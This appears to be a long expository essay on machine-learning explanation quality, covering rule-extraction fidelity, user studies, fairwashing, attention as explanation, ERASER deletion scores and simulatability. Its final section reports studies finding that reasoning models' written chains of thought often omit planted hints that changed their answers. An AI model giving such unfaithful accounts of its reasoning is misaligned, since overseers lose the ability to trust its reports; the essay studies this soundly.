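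It is unclear how far the results apply to extracted trees. A tree with 11 leaves and two outcomes per test has 10 internal nodes, about the same as TREPAN's average of 10.7 on heart disease. But TREPAN's nodes often contained M-of-N tests, so those trees had 24.4 feature references on average. Neither Piltaver and colleagues nor Huysmans and colleagues tested the M-of-N form, so their experiments don't show how much harder such a test is than an ordinary one.

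People also perform better on subjects they know, so Piltaver and colleagues chose animals, a familiar subject, to keep that effect out of their comparison between trees. A telephone engineer would have a similar advantage over a student when reading a tree about line faults, and the student would also be unable to tell whether a condition was absurd.

### When readers prefer the longer model

In another experiment from 2011, Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson showed students pairs of models and asked which was more understandable. Three of the programs that generated the models produced trees and three produced rules. The students found trees more understandable than rules, according to Piltaver and colleagues.

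The students judged larger models easier to understand when the data set concerned labour agreements, a subject the researchers expected them to know something about, but preferred smaller models when it concerned the fitting of contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggested that people who know a subject can use the extra steps and attributes, which only burden people who don't.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two data sets. These differ in more than familiarity, and the researchers estimated the students' knowledge instead of testing it. Later accounts also disagree about the number of students and the result. Piltaver and colleagues give the number as 50 and report that complexity reduced understandability, while Kliegr and Fürnkranz and colleagues give 100 and report the split result.

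In a larger series of experiments, Fürnkranz and colleagues collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, recruited on a crowdsourcing website. The first experiment, on rule length, produced 1,002 of these judgments. Participants saw a short rule and a long rule that made the same kind of prediction, and rated on a five-point scale which was more plausible. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise. The long rule required a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print.

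The researchers picked pairs of rules that covered similar numbers of examples. They chose topics that participants could understand but had no expertise in, so that participants would have to rely on common sense. The table gives the rank correlation between the difference in the rules' length and participants' preference. It can range from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

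| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic deaths by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

People did not favour shorter rules on any of the four subjects. They leaned towards longer ones for cities and mushrooms, and the correlations for traffic and films were not significantly different from zero.

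The mushroom result looks the strongest, but it rests on only ten pairs of rules, each judged 25 times. The analysis treated every judgment as independent, although many came from the same person or concerned the same pair. The result is therefore less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. Peculiarities of two or three mushroom rules could account for much of the effect.

People can sensibly prefer a longer rule because it can tell them more. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to tell elephants from other animals, but a description that adds the size, grey skin, tusks and ears is more useful to someone who has never seen one. Fürnkranz and colleagues call the first kind of rule discriminative and the second characteristic, terms that go back to Michalski. Most learning programs look for discriminative rules because they need only a few good conditions to classify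 correctly. The doctors who rejected short rules in the 1990s probably wanted something closer to a description of the patient.

A less sensible reason is the conjunction fallacy, in which an extra condition can make a statement sound more convincing while making it less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda who had been concerned with social justice as a student, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, though it cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

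Some readers may also misunderstand "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" normally means everyone in either group, not only the people who belong to both. To check whether this affected the results, Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the city and mushroom experiments with extra screening questions. To answer these correctly, participants had to notice that one of the rules contained conditions that could not both be true.

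Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules about cities disappeared, with the correlation falling from 0.20 to −0.03. For mushrooms it fell from 0.37 to 0.28 and remained significant. So misreading "and" may explain the preference for longer city rules, but not all of the preference for longer mushroom rules.

Without the extra questions, 11% of participants failed the entry quiz for cities and 13% failed the one for mushrooms. With them, 31% and 44% failed. The quiz contained other questions too, and some people may have been careless, but many could not reliably recognise an impossible combination of conditions. The case for if-then rules assumes that people understand what "and" means in them, and counting antecedents does not test that assumption.

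Kliegr, whose thesis reports the same series of experiments, concluded that rules should be shorter. If extra conditions can make a rule more persuasive than it deserves, removing them gives readers fewer chances to go wrong. Kliegr therefore wrote a program that trims rules after learning. Across 22 data sets, it cut the total number of conditions by an average of 53% with no loss of accuracy. This recommendation is compatible with people's preference for long rules, because the rules people find convincing are not necessarily the ones that help them judge correctly.

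In a further experiment with rules about films, Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants how well each rule had performed. One rule predicted that English-language films would have bad ratings and was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. Another added the condition that the film came out in 2010 and was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. The second rule covered so few films that the one-point difference is meaningless, and the first figure is much more reliable. Yet across all the film rules, people tended to prefer those with a higher percentage of correct predictions (τ = 0.24), and their preferences were not significantly related to the number of films on which the percentage was based (τ = −0.08).

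The same habit could mislead someone reading extracted rules listed with their fidelity scores. A rule that matched the network on all 8 of the test patients it covered would look better than one that matched it on 190 out of 200. But a rule that disagrees with the network on one patient in ten still has a 43% chance of matching it on all eight.

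## Can rules match a network's outputs and still misdescribe how it decides?

A fidelity score from eight patients is unreliable, but a score from thousands can also mislead, because fidelity measures only whether the rules and the network give the same answers. When two features nearly always have the same value, rules can match the network's answers by testing a feature the network ignores.

### A rule that tests the wrong feature

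Suppose a hospital's network classifies patients as "high risk" or "low risk". Its inputs include whether the patient is too ill to stand and which of two X-ray machines the staff used. Patients have to stand at the fixed machine, so staff wheel a portable one to those who can't. The network has learned to answer "high risk" whenever the X-ray came from the portable machine, and nothing else affects its answer. An extraction program produces a different rule: if the patient can't stand, then high risk, and otherwise low risk. On 1,000 test patients the two compare as follows:

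| Can the patient stand? | X-ray machine | Patients | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | portable | 198 | high risk | high risk |
| no | fixed | 2 | low risk | high risk |
| yes | portable | 8 | high risk | low risk |
| yes | fixed | 792 | low risk | low risk |

The rule matches the network's answer for 990 of the 1,000 patients, a fidelity of 99%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still 0.97. With a smaller test set, the problem could go unnoticed. If 1% of patients are exceptions, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and fidelity would then be 100%.

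Now the fixed machine breaks down, and staff use the portable one for everyone. If the next 1,000 patients are as ill as the last, the network classifies all of them as high risk, but the rule still selects only the 200 who can't stand. Fidelity drops from 99% to 20%. A doctor who had read the rule and found it medically sensible would have had no reason to expect any change.

That week, the rule would probably be a better guide to the patients' health than the network. Testing the wrong feature may even improve a rule meant as a readable replacement for the network, which is the first of Zhou's two goals, but it is a serious fault in a rule meant to show how the network decides.

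Measuring fidelity on real cases, as Craven did, hides the fault in this example. TREPAN's artificial cases might have exposed it, because TREPAN draws features mostly independently of one another. About 32% of its generated patients would either be able to stand and have a portable X-ray or be unable to stand and have a fixed one. The network's answers for these patients would show that the type of X-ray machine affects its output, and the tree would probably include a test for it. Such unrealistic combinations lowered fidelity on the telephone task, but they are useful for finding out which features a network uses.

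Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still misdescribe how a model decides. In their proof, two features always have the same value. The model answers "yes" when the second feature is at least zero, and the explanation answers "yes" when the first feature is at least zero. The explanation therefore matches the model in every case that can occur, even though they use different features.

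The error can also make a model look worse than it is. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation could use race to reproduce the answers of a model that uses only those two. Rudin did not show that COMPAS ignores race, only that the approximation could not settle whether it does. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes such mismatches between the variables in a model and those in its explanation as common, because variables in real data are so often correlated.

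### Thousands of trees that fit equally well

Usually, many more than two rules fit the same examples. Pazzani and colleagues' figure of more than 25,000 decision trees that fit the same 20 examples came from *Exploring the Decision Forest* (1994), in which Murphy and Pazzani used a massively parallel computer to build every tree consistent with a set of examples. Their main problem had five yes/no features, A, B, X, Y and Z, and the correct answer was "yes" if A and B were both true or if X, Y and Z were all true. In each of 100 trials, they drew 20 of the 32 possible inputs at random and kept the other 12 for testing.

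The average numbers of trees of each size add up to roughly 27,000. Only about 400 of these trees also classified the 12 remaining inputs correctly.

These trees fitted the correct labels and were not extracted from a network. But if a network had learned this concept perfectly, and a researcher had extracted the same trees from it and scored them on the same 20 inputs, all 27,000 or so would have a fidelity of 100%. More than 98% of them would still disagree with the network on at least one other input. Choosing the smallest tree would not help, because representing the concept takes at least eight internal nodes, and some smaller trees fitted the 20 examples by luck.

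More examples eliminate the trees that are wrong on other inputs, but more than one tree remains. Murphy and Pazzani counted 72 different eight-node trees that classify all 32 inputs correctly. The first test must be on A or B, which gives two choices, and the other is tested next if the first is true. Tests on X, Y and Z then appear in two separate places, each in any of six orders, which gives 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 trees.

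All 72 trees have the same fidelity, accuracy and number of nodes on any set of examples. They differ in the order of their tests, but a network need not test its inputs in any order, since it can process all five at once. A reader who takes a tree's first test to be the network's first step is misreading the tree. Craven described a more modest aim for TREPAN, which was to produce a tree that "approximates the function represented by the model". A function in this sense only pairs inputs with answers, and many different procedures can compute the same one.

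Rules with high fidelity can still misdescribe a network in two ways. They can be wrong about which input matters, as the hospital rule is, and a test with the right patients can reveal this. They can also be wrong about the steps between input and answer. Even a tree that gives the network's answer for every possible input can have this second fault, which no comparison of answers can detect.

Extra constraints, such as Pazzani and colleagues' requirement that rules agree with medical knowledge, can help us choose among equally good classifiers. In rule extraction, however, they can favour the misleading description. A doctor choosing between "can't stand" and "portable machine" would pick the first because it makes medical sense.

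### Was consistency a safeguard?

Consistency, the fourth criterion in the 1995 framework, seems like it should guard against arbitrary rules. If another training run produces rules that classify the same patients differently, the first set was presumably due partly to chance. Researchers were readier to repeat the definition than to measure consistency. Craven, for example, did not report it. Zhou kept the criterion for both of his goals but set it aside to simplify the discussion.

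Consistency, as the framework defined it, could not have revealed the error in the hospital example. Suppose one extraction gives the rule about standing and the next gives a rule about the X-ray machine. The two rules classify 99% of the test patients alike, so they count as highly consistent even though they use different features. The 72 trees are perfectly consistent by the same definition.

This measure also adds little information beyond fidelity when the rules come from the same network. If two trees each match the network on 94.1% of cases, they can differ from each other on at most 11.8% of cases (5.9% + 5.9%).

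Johansson, König and Niklasson (2007), in *Inconsistency*, used a stricter definition of consistency, under which an algorithm must produce similar rules each time it is applied to the same problem. They argued that this criterion was overvalued. Their interest was partly practical, because extraction programs based on evolutionary algorithms search partly at random and rarely produce the same rules twice. In one experiment on public data sets, they extracted rules from ensembles of neural networks and could usually get several different rule sets with similarly high accuracy. They questioned why any one of these should be considered superior, and thought that having several good descriptions was an advantage.

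In a second experiment, they combined many extracted trees to estimate probabilities. The simplest way is to count votes, so if seven of ten trees predict "disease", the estimate is 70%. Ten identical trees would always agree, so the method needs trees that differ.

Their argument is convincing when the aim is an accurate and readable classifier. But if the aim is to understand the network, two rule sets that attribute the same decision to different inputs can't both be right about it. Even then, getting different rules is better than always getting the same wrong ones. A program that broke every tie by choosing the alphabetically first feature would be consistent but arbitrary. If ten extractions split between standing and the X-ray machine, the doctor would at least know that the data don't settle which of them the network uses.

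### A fair-looking summary of an unfair model

When many descriptions score about equally well, someone can choose the most flattering one. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues tested how far this could go. They imagined a company that must explain its model's decisions to a group complaining of discrimination, and that looks for an explanation fairer than the model.

They used two data sets. The first describes 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The second describes 6,167 offenders in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Both models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a given prediction, comparing men with women in the first data set and racial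 groups in the second. For each data set they generated 600 rule lists with different balances of fidelity, fairness and length, and selected the one with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the model.

| Data set | Model's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Rule list's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

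They also ran an auditing program that ranks features by their influence on a model's answers. In the income task, gender ranked second for the model but last for the rule list. In the reoffending task, race fell from fifth to thirteenth. An auditor who saw only the rule list would have missed most of what the audit of the model found.

The income result is more worrying. The rule list for reoffending disagrees with its model on a quarter of the cases, which should make readers suspicious, but a much more faithful list could look just as fair. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and a model approves 30% of the men and 17% of the women. Rules that copy every decision, except that they approve another 7.2% of all women, would reduce the gap from 13 percentage points to 5.8 and disagree with the model on only 3.6% of people. Because fidelity is averaged over everyone, it can be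 high even when the complaint is about the few decisions on which the rules and the model differ.

Deception was even easier when explaining one decision at a time. Aïvodji and colleagues studied 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and for whom the model's decisions about similar people in the data were noticeably unequal. For every woman, they found a rule list that gave the same answer as the model but showed no unfairness among similar people.

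In the 2019 experiments, fidelity was slightly lower for people outside the complaining group, which suggested that new cases might expose a misleading explanation. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that their misleading explanations also worked for people outside the original group, and even for other models. They proposed measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity explanations. If some of these look fair and others very unfair, a single fair-looking one is poor evidence that the model is fair.

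### Would readers trust a model they should reject?

A misleading rule set does harm only if people believe it. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether people do, using law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They first showed 47 students the 37 features in a data set of about 32,000 defendants and asked which ones a model should and should not use. The students were clearest about leaving out race and gender, and they most wanted the model to consider earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

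The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. They made it out of readable rules so that they could show it to some participants and test whether people who knew how it worked would trust it. They also prepared three rule sets that imitated it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the imitations, picked at random, along with its fidelity. The students were asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

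| What the students saw | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and both wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students judged the same model, and the three imitations of it differed in fidelity by at most 1.6 percentage points. The difference was whether race and gender appeared in them, and the students' written reasons also suggested that this affected their judgments. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the students evidently still drew conclusions about how the model decided.

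Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little. The difference between 10% and 70% is still too large to confidently attribute to chance, but the 18-point difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. The study is therefore much better evidence for the effect of omitting race and gender than for the effect of adding the wanted features.

The rules in the second row also matched the model's outputs closely, but they mentioned race and gender, and nearly all the students who saw them rejected the model. A high-fidelity summary can therefore lead readers to the right judgment, but they can't tell from the fidelity score whether a given summary will do that or mislead them.

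### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin went further, writing that "Explanations must be wrong". She argued that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. A reader who doesn't know which cases those are can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the model either. If the explanation always agrees with the model, nobody needs the model, because people could use the explanation instead.

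She recommended building a readable model from the start for high-stakes decisions. Such a model is its own explanation, so there is no gap between the two to measure. When people do approximate a black box, she wanted them to call the results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Her wording would suit most extracted rules. In the hospital example, it is true that the network mostly predicts high risk for patients who can't stand, but false that it does so because they can't stand.

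The recommendation depends on whether a readable model can be accurate enough. Rudin reported that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on data with meaningful features, and that three short rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In Craven's heart-disease task, by contrast, the networks were 8 points more accurate than the better of the two tree learners, though programs for learning trees and rules have improved since 1996.

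Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turned part of Rudin's argument into a theorem. He measured a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same output for every input. An explanation less complex than the model must differ from it on some input. Otherwise, the explanation's shortest program would also reproduce the model's outputs, and the model would be no more complex than the explanation.

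The theorem concerns the complexity of a network's answers, not the number of its weights, so a huge network can have a short and perfect explanation if its answers follow a simple pattern. No one can calculate the shortest program in general, so the theorem seldom settles whether a particular network has a short description. A difference on one input in a billion is enough to satisfy the theorem, which is why Rao distinguished average error from worst-case error. Program length also uses size as a proxy for comprehensibility, so it has the same weaknesses as counting nodes.

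### What a partial summary is good for

Rudin's second branch assumes that an explanation covers every input. Thrun's rules for the robot arm were provably exact where they applied, but the network was still needed elsewhere. Rao likewise showed that an explanation of a model's behaviour in one region can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model.

The first branch is weaker if readers can find out where the errors are. In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (2022), Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl built trees in which each leaf has an interval for the probability that the tree agrees with the network there. A user can then rely on a leaf with a narrow interval near 100% and be careful with the others. This is more useful than knowing only that the rules are wrong 10% of the time, but it still measures agreement on cases like those already seen. In the hospital example, both leaves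 would have shown high agreement until the machine broke down.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares approximate explanations with idealised scientific models, which leave things out and still help people understand. Such explanations can help too, provided users know where they depart from the truth. The paper correctly adds that a model built to be readable from the start is also only an approximation of the world. However, extracted rules can be wrong about the network as well as the patients, while a readable model is never wrong about its own decisions.

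Whether a summary is good enough depends on its use. A hospital manager who needs to know how many patients the network will flag next month can safely use the rule about standing, as long as the X-ray routine stays the same, but a doctor can't use it to judge whether the network's reasons are medically sound. When features vary independently in the test cases, rules that test the wrong ones lose fidelity, so a high score is some evidence that the rules have the right ones. The critics described in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) therefore go too far when they say that any match between a post-hoc explanation and the model's reasoning is a matter of chance.

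*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that a scientist may know that a model predicts well and what it relies on without knowing whether the model's process matches the one behind the phenomenon. A biologist could extract rules that correctly identify the codons a network uses to distinguish coding from noncoding DNA and still not learn how a cell does so.

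### Pulling the features apart

Anyone who can query the network can also test it on altered inputs. Suppose the hospital changes only the X-ray machine entry in its 1,000 test records, from fixed to portable or the reverse. The network changes its answer for every patient, while the rule's answers stay the same. Agreement falls from 99% to 1%, which reveals the rule's mistake before a machine breaks.

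Lakkaraju and Bastani tried a related remedy with the six students they had kept out of the main experiment. These students could ask for different explanations of the bail model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the result is much closer to the 9.1% who trusted it after seeing the model itself than to the 70% and 88% who trusted it after seeing rules without race and gender.

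Changing a network's inputs one feature at a time takes little computation, but it can miss effects that appear only when two features change together, and nobody can try every combination of the 57 features in the promoter task. Some alterations produce impossible cases, such as a pregnant man, and the network's output for these may not show how it treats real patients. Testing with altered inputs also requires access to the network, so the people in Aïvodji and colleagues' scenario, who receive a rule list from the company they are complaining about, can't do it.

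## How do these criteria relate to the later dispute over faithful and plausible explanations?

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) later distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The rule about patients who can't stand is plausible but unfaithful, because a doctor would find it convincing even though the hospital's network takes no account of whether patients can stand.

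Some methods produce plausible explanations by training a program to imitate ones that people have written, but nothing in this training ties the program's text to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in court, where a judge might take it as a true account of why a program expects a defendant to reoffend.

### Why people's opinions can't measure faithfulness

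Jacovi and Goldberg ruled out asking people whether an explanation is faithful. Someone who could recognise the model's reasoning would not need the explanation, so people's answers can only measure plausibility. They also ruled out comparing explanations with ones people have marked as correct, since a faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction should describe the mistake.

Better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness either. An imagined system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

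Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the model and leaves something out, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input where the two differ. Researchers had been publishing such counterexamples for one method after another. Jacovi and Goldberg called this unproductive and asked for measures of how faithful a method is. Such measures might show that a method is faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions, or that it is faithful only for some kinds of input. They left it to others to develop these measures.

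### Where the old criteria fit

Jacovi and Goldberg treat fidelity, one of the 1990s criteria, as a test of faithfulness when an explanation can make decisions of its own, as a decision tree or rule list can. They also mention that readability is distinct from plausibility. The other comparisons in this table are inferences from the definitions, not their claims.

| Earlier criterion | Relation to the later terms |
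|---|---|
| Fidelity | Covers outputs only, while faithfulness concerns the process behind them |
| Accuracy | Neither term: a faithful account of a mistake is still about a mistake, and people can find a false rule convincing |
| Comprehensibility | Not plausibility: a reader can understand a rule perfectly and think it absurd |
| Justifiability | Close to plausibility, since experts tend to believe rules that fit what they already know |

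Linking fidelity to faithfulness depends on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption behind many published tests, but did not defend it. Models that reason identically must give identical answers, so imperfect fidelity proves that the rules do not fully capture the network's reasoning. But models that give identical answers can reason differently. The 72 trees that Murphy and Pazzani counted give the same answer to every input but test the features in different orders, so even perfect fidelity does not establish faithfulness.

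### The dispute over attention

The false half of that assumption mattered in a dispute that began in 2019. Many language-processing networks of the time read a text word by word and produced a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. A component called attention gave the hidden states weights that added up to 1, and the network based its answer on the weighted average. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map and presented the most heavily weighted words as the reason for the answer.

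Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words matter to a network's output. They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word's input, and how far the output moves when the word is left out. The rank correlation between attention and the first measure averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both. They suspected that the hidden states caused the weaker correlations. In a network that reads in sequence, the hidden state for one word also carries information about its neighbours, so a large weight on it need not mean that the word itself matters.

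They then kept the rest of the network fixed and looked for very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the network classified the review as negative with equal confidence. They found such alternatives for many texts, and even shuffling the weights at random often made little difference. Hospital records of diabetic patients were an exception, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

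Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the second experiment because Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights into a trained network, one text at a time, and no network had produced those weights. They also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, not the only one, so a second explanation does not make it false.

They ran four tests of their own. They gave all words equal weight, and on two sets of news texts the network did almost as well as before, so attention could hardly explain its answers there. They retrained the network from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. On the diabetes records they varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, which made the alternative weights look less remarkable. They also trained complete networks to imitate the original's answers while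 using different weights. This was harder than changing weights one text at a time, but it worked. On film reviews, one such network had clearly different weights and an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

In the remaining test, they passed the weights to a simpler model that looked at each word without its context. The table gives its F1 scores.

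| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| A network trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler model most on every task except anaemia, where the imitation's weights did equally well. Attention had evidently learned something about which words matter. But helping a different model shows that the weights are informative about the task, not whether they describe the original network's reasoning, so the test is closer to a measure of accuracy than of fidelity.

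Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations. Someone who wants a plausible reason for a prediction need not worry that other plausible reasons exist, but does need to test the heat maps on people, which neither side had done. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that the alternative networks were a reason for caution there. That concession may go too far, because a second network that gives the same answers with different weights does not show that the first network's weights misrepresent how it works. Each network may be using the weights it displays.

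*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) later asked why anyone who wanted faithful importance scores should use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks on which attention did correlate with other importance measures, and studied whether attention heat maps increased people's trust in the model and reliance on it. They concluded that attention failed this test too, although an unfaithful explanation could pass it.

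### Deleting the words that are supposed to matter

If a network relied on certain words, its confidence should fall when they are gone. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark on this idea, with seven collections of texts in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for text x, and let r be the words that an explanation picks out. The two scores are

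comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

A high comprehensiveness score means the model's prediction depended on the chosen words. A *low* sufficiency score means those words alone are nearly enough to produce the prediction.

Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability that a review containing the words "superb" and "moving" is positive, and an explanation picks out only "superb". Removing that word lowers the probability only to 90%, because "moving" remains, so comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, which is poor. Keeping only that word gives 92%, so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03, which is good. If the explanation picks out both words and removing them lowers the probability to 30%, comprehensiveness rises to 0.65. The first explanation included a real reason but not all of them, which a single score would not have shown.

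DeYoung and colleagues used these scores to compare attention with LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. It does for a single prediction roughly what TREPAN does for a whole network. They averaged the deletion scores over explanations of different lengths, and measured agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 1 by how highly each method ranked the words people had marked.

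| Data | Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| | Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 |
| Questions about Wikipedia passages | Attention | 0.525 | 0.010 |
| | LIME | 0.073 | 0.028 |
| | Random order | 0.074 | 0.000 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 |
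| | Random order | 0.357 | 0.081 |

Attention agreed with people more than LIME did on five of the seven collections, but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness on all seven. This is good evidence that a method can give more plausible explanations in practice without giving more faithful ones, and that a researcher who checked only agreement with people would often have chosen the wrong method. The size of LIME's advantage is less meaningful, because LIME finds important words by altering the input and watching the output, which is nearly what the comprehensiveness test does.

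A more serious problem with deletion is that it creates texts unlike any the model was trained on. If the model's confidence drops, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may simply handle broken text badly. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, attribute this objection to Hooker and colleagues but think it needs a stronger basis. They point out that, for one particular trained model, removing the words certainly caused the drop, but the size of the drop may depend on chance factors in training.

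Their example is a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a blank symbol and compares the two outputs. The model never saw the blank in training, so its output for the blank depends largely on its starting weights and settings rather than on what it learned from the data. The word's importance score could therefore change if the model were trained again, which readers of an explanation don't expect.

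Hase and colleagues proposed training on a second copy of each example with most of its words removed, so that such texts are no longer unlike the model's training data. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six data sets. The remedy suits people who are about to train a model, but anyone who has to explain an existing network would have to retrain it, and the explanation would then describe the new network.

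### Can a reader predict the model?

A written explanation can't classify examples as a decision tree can, so it has no fidelity score of its own. But a person or program can read it and try to predict what the model will do, and simulatability is how well they succeed. Jacovi and Goldberg describe such tests as a way to extend fidelity to explanations that make no decisions. These tests don't conflict with their rule against human judgment, because researchers check the readers' predictions against the model's real output rather than asking readers whether the explanation seems good.

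An explanation can make a model's answer trivial to predict by giving it away. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a question about what marathon runners may be prone to if they push themselves too hard. The model answered "exhaustion" and explained that such people are likely to be exhausted. Anyone could predict the answer from that explanation without learning how the model chose it. Such leaks are common. Explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one data set and 97% in another.

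To correct for this, Hase and colleagues used a second language model as the reader, after checking it against human readers in two experiments. They counted an explanation as leaking if the reader could predict the answer from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. For leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, they calculated the gain G, which is the reader's accuracy with the question and explanation minus its accuracy with the question only. The final score is

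LAS = ½ (G for leaking explanations + G for non-leaking explanations).

If 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 35 percentage points, while the other 10 raise it by 5, the average gain is 32 points. The adjusted score is 20 because it weights the two groups equally. When 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% still count for half the score, so a few odd cases can change the result.

A different remedy is to ask about a new input. *Counterfactual* simulatability tests whether an explanation of one answer helps a reader predict the model's answer to a related question, so an explanation that only repeats the first answer is of little use. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied this test to language models. The related question has to be close enough to the first, however. In one of the paper's examples, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the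 hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one, and the reader must predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A wrong prediction may only mean that the reader doesn't know what the model believes about dollar bills.

Simulatability has the same main weakness as fidelity. The rule about patients who can't stand would help a doctor predict the output of the hospital's network, but only until the X-ray routine changed.

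### Planting a hint

Language models can now write out their reasoning in steps before giving an answer. Many people read these steps, called a chain of thought, as an explanation. To test the explanation, researchers can introduce an influence on the answer, measure its effect, and check whether the steps mention it. Changing the X-ray entry in the hospital's records applies the same idea.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the design to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading features to prompts. In some prompts, an expert appeared to favour a particular answer. In others, the positions of the correct answers in the worked examples followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. According to an online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, if the question shaped the answer only through the written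 steps, two prompts with nearly the same steps should get the same answer. If the answers differ with the planted feature, something other than the written steps must be affecting them.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and, according to Young, counted how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

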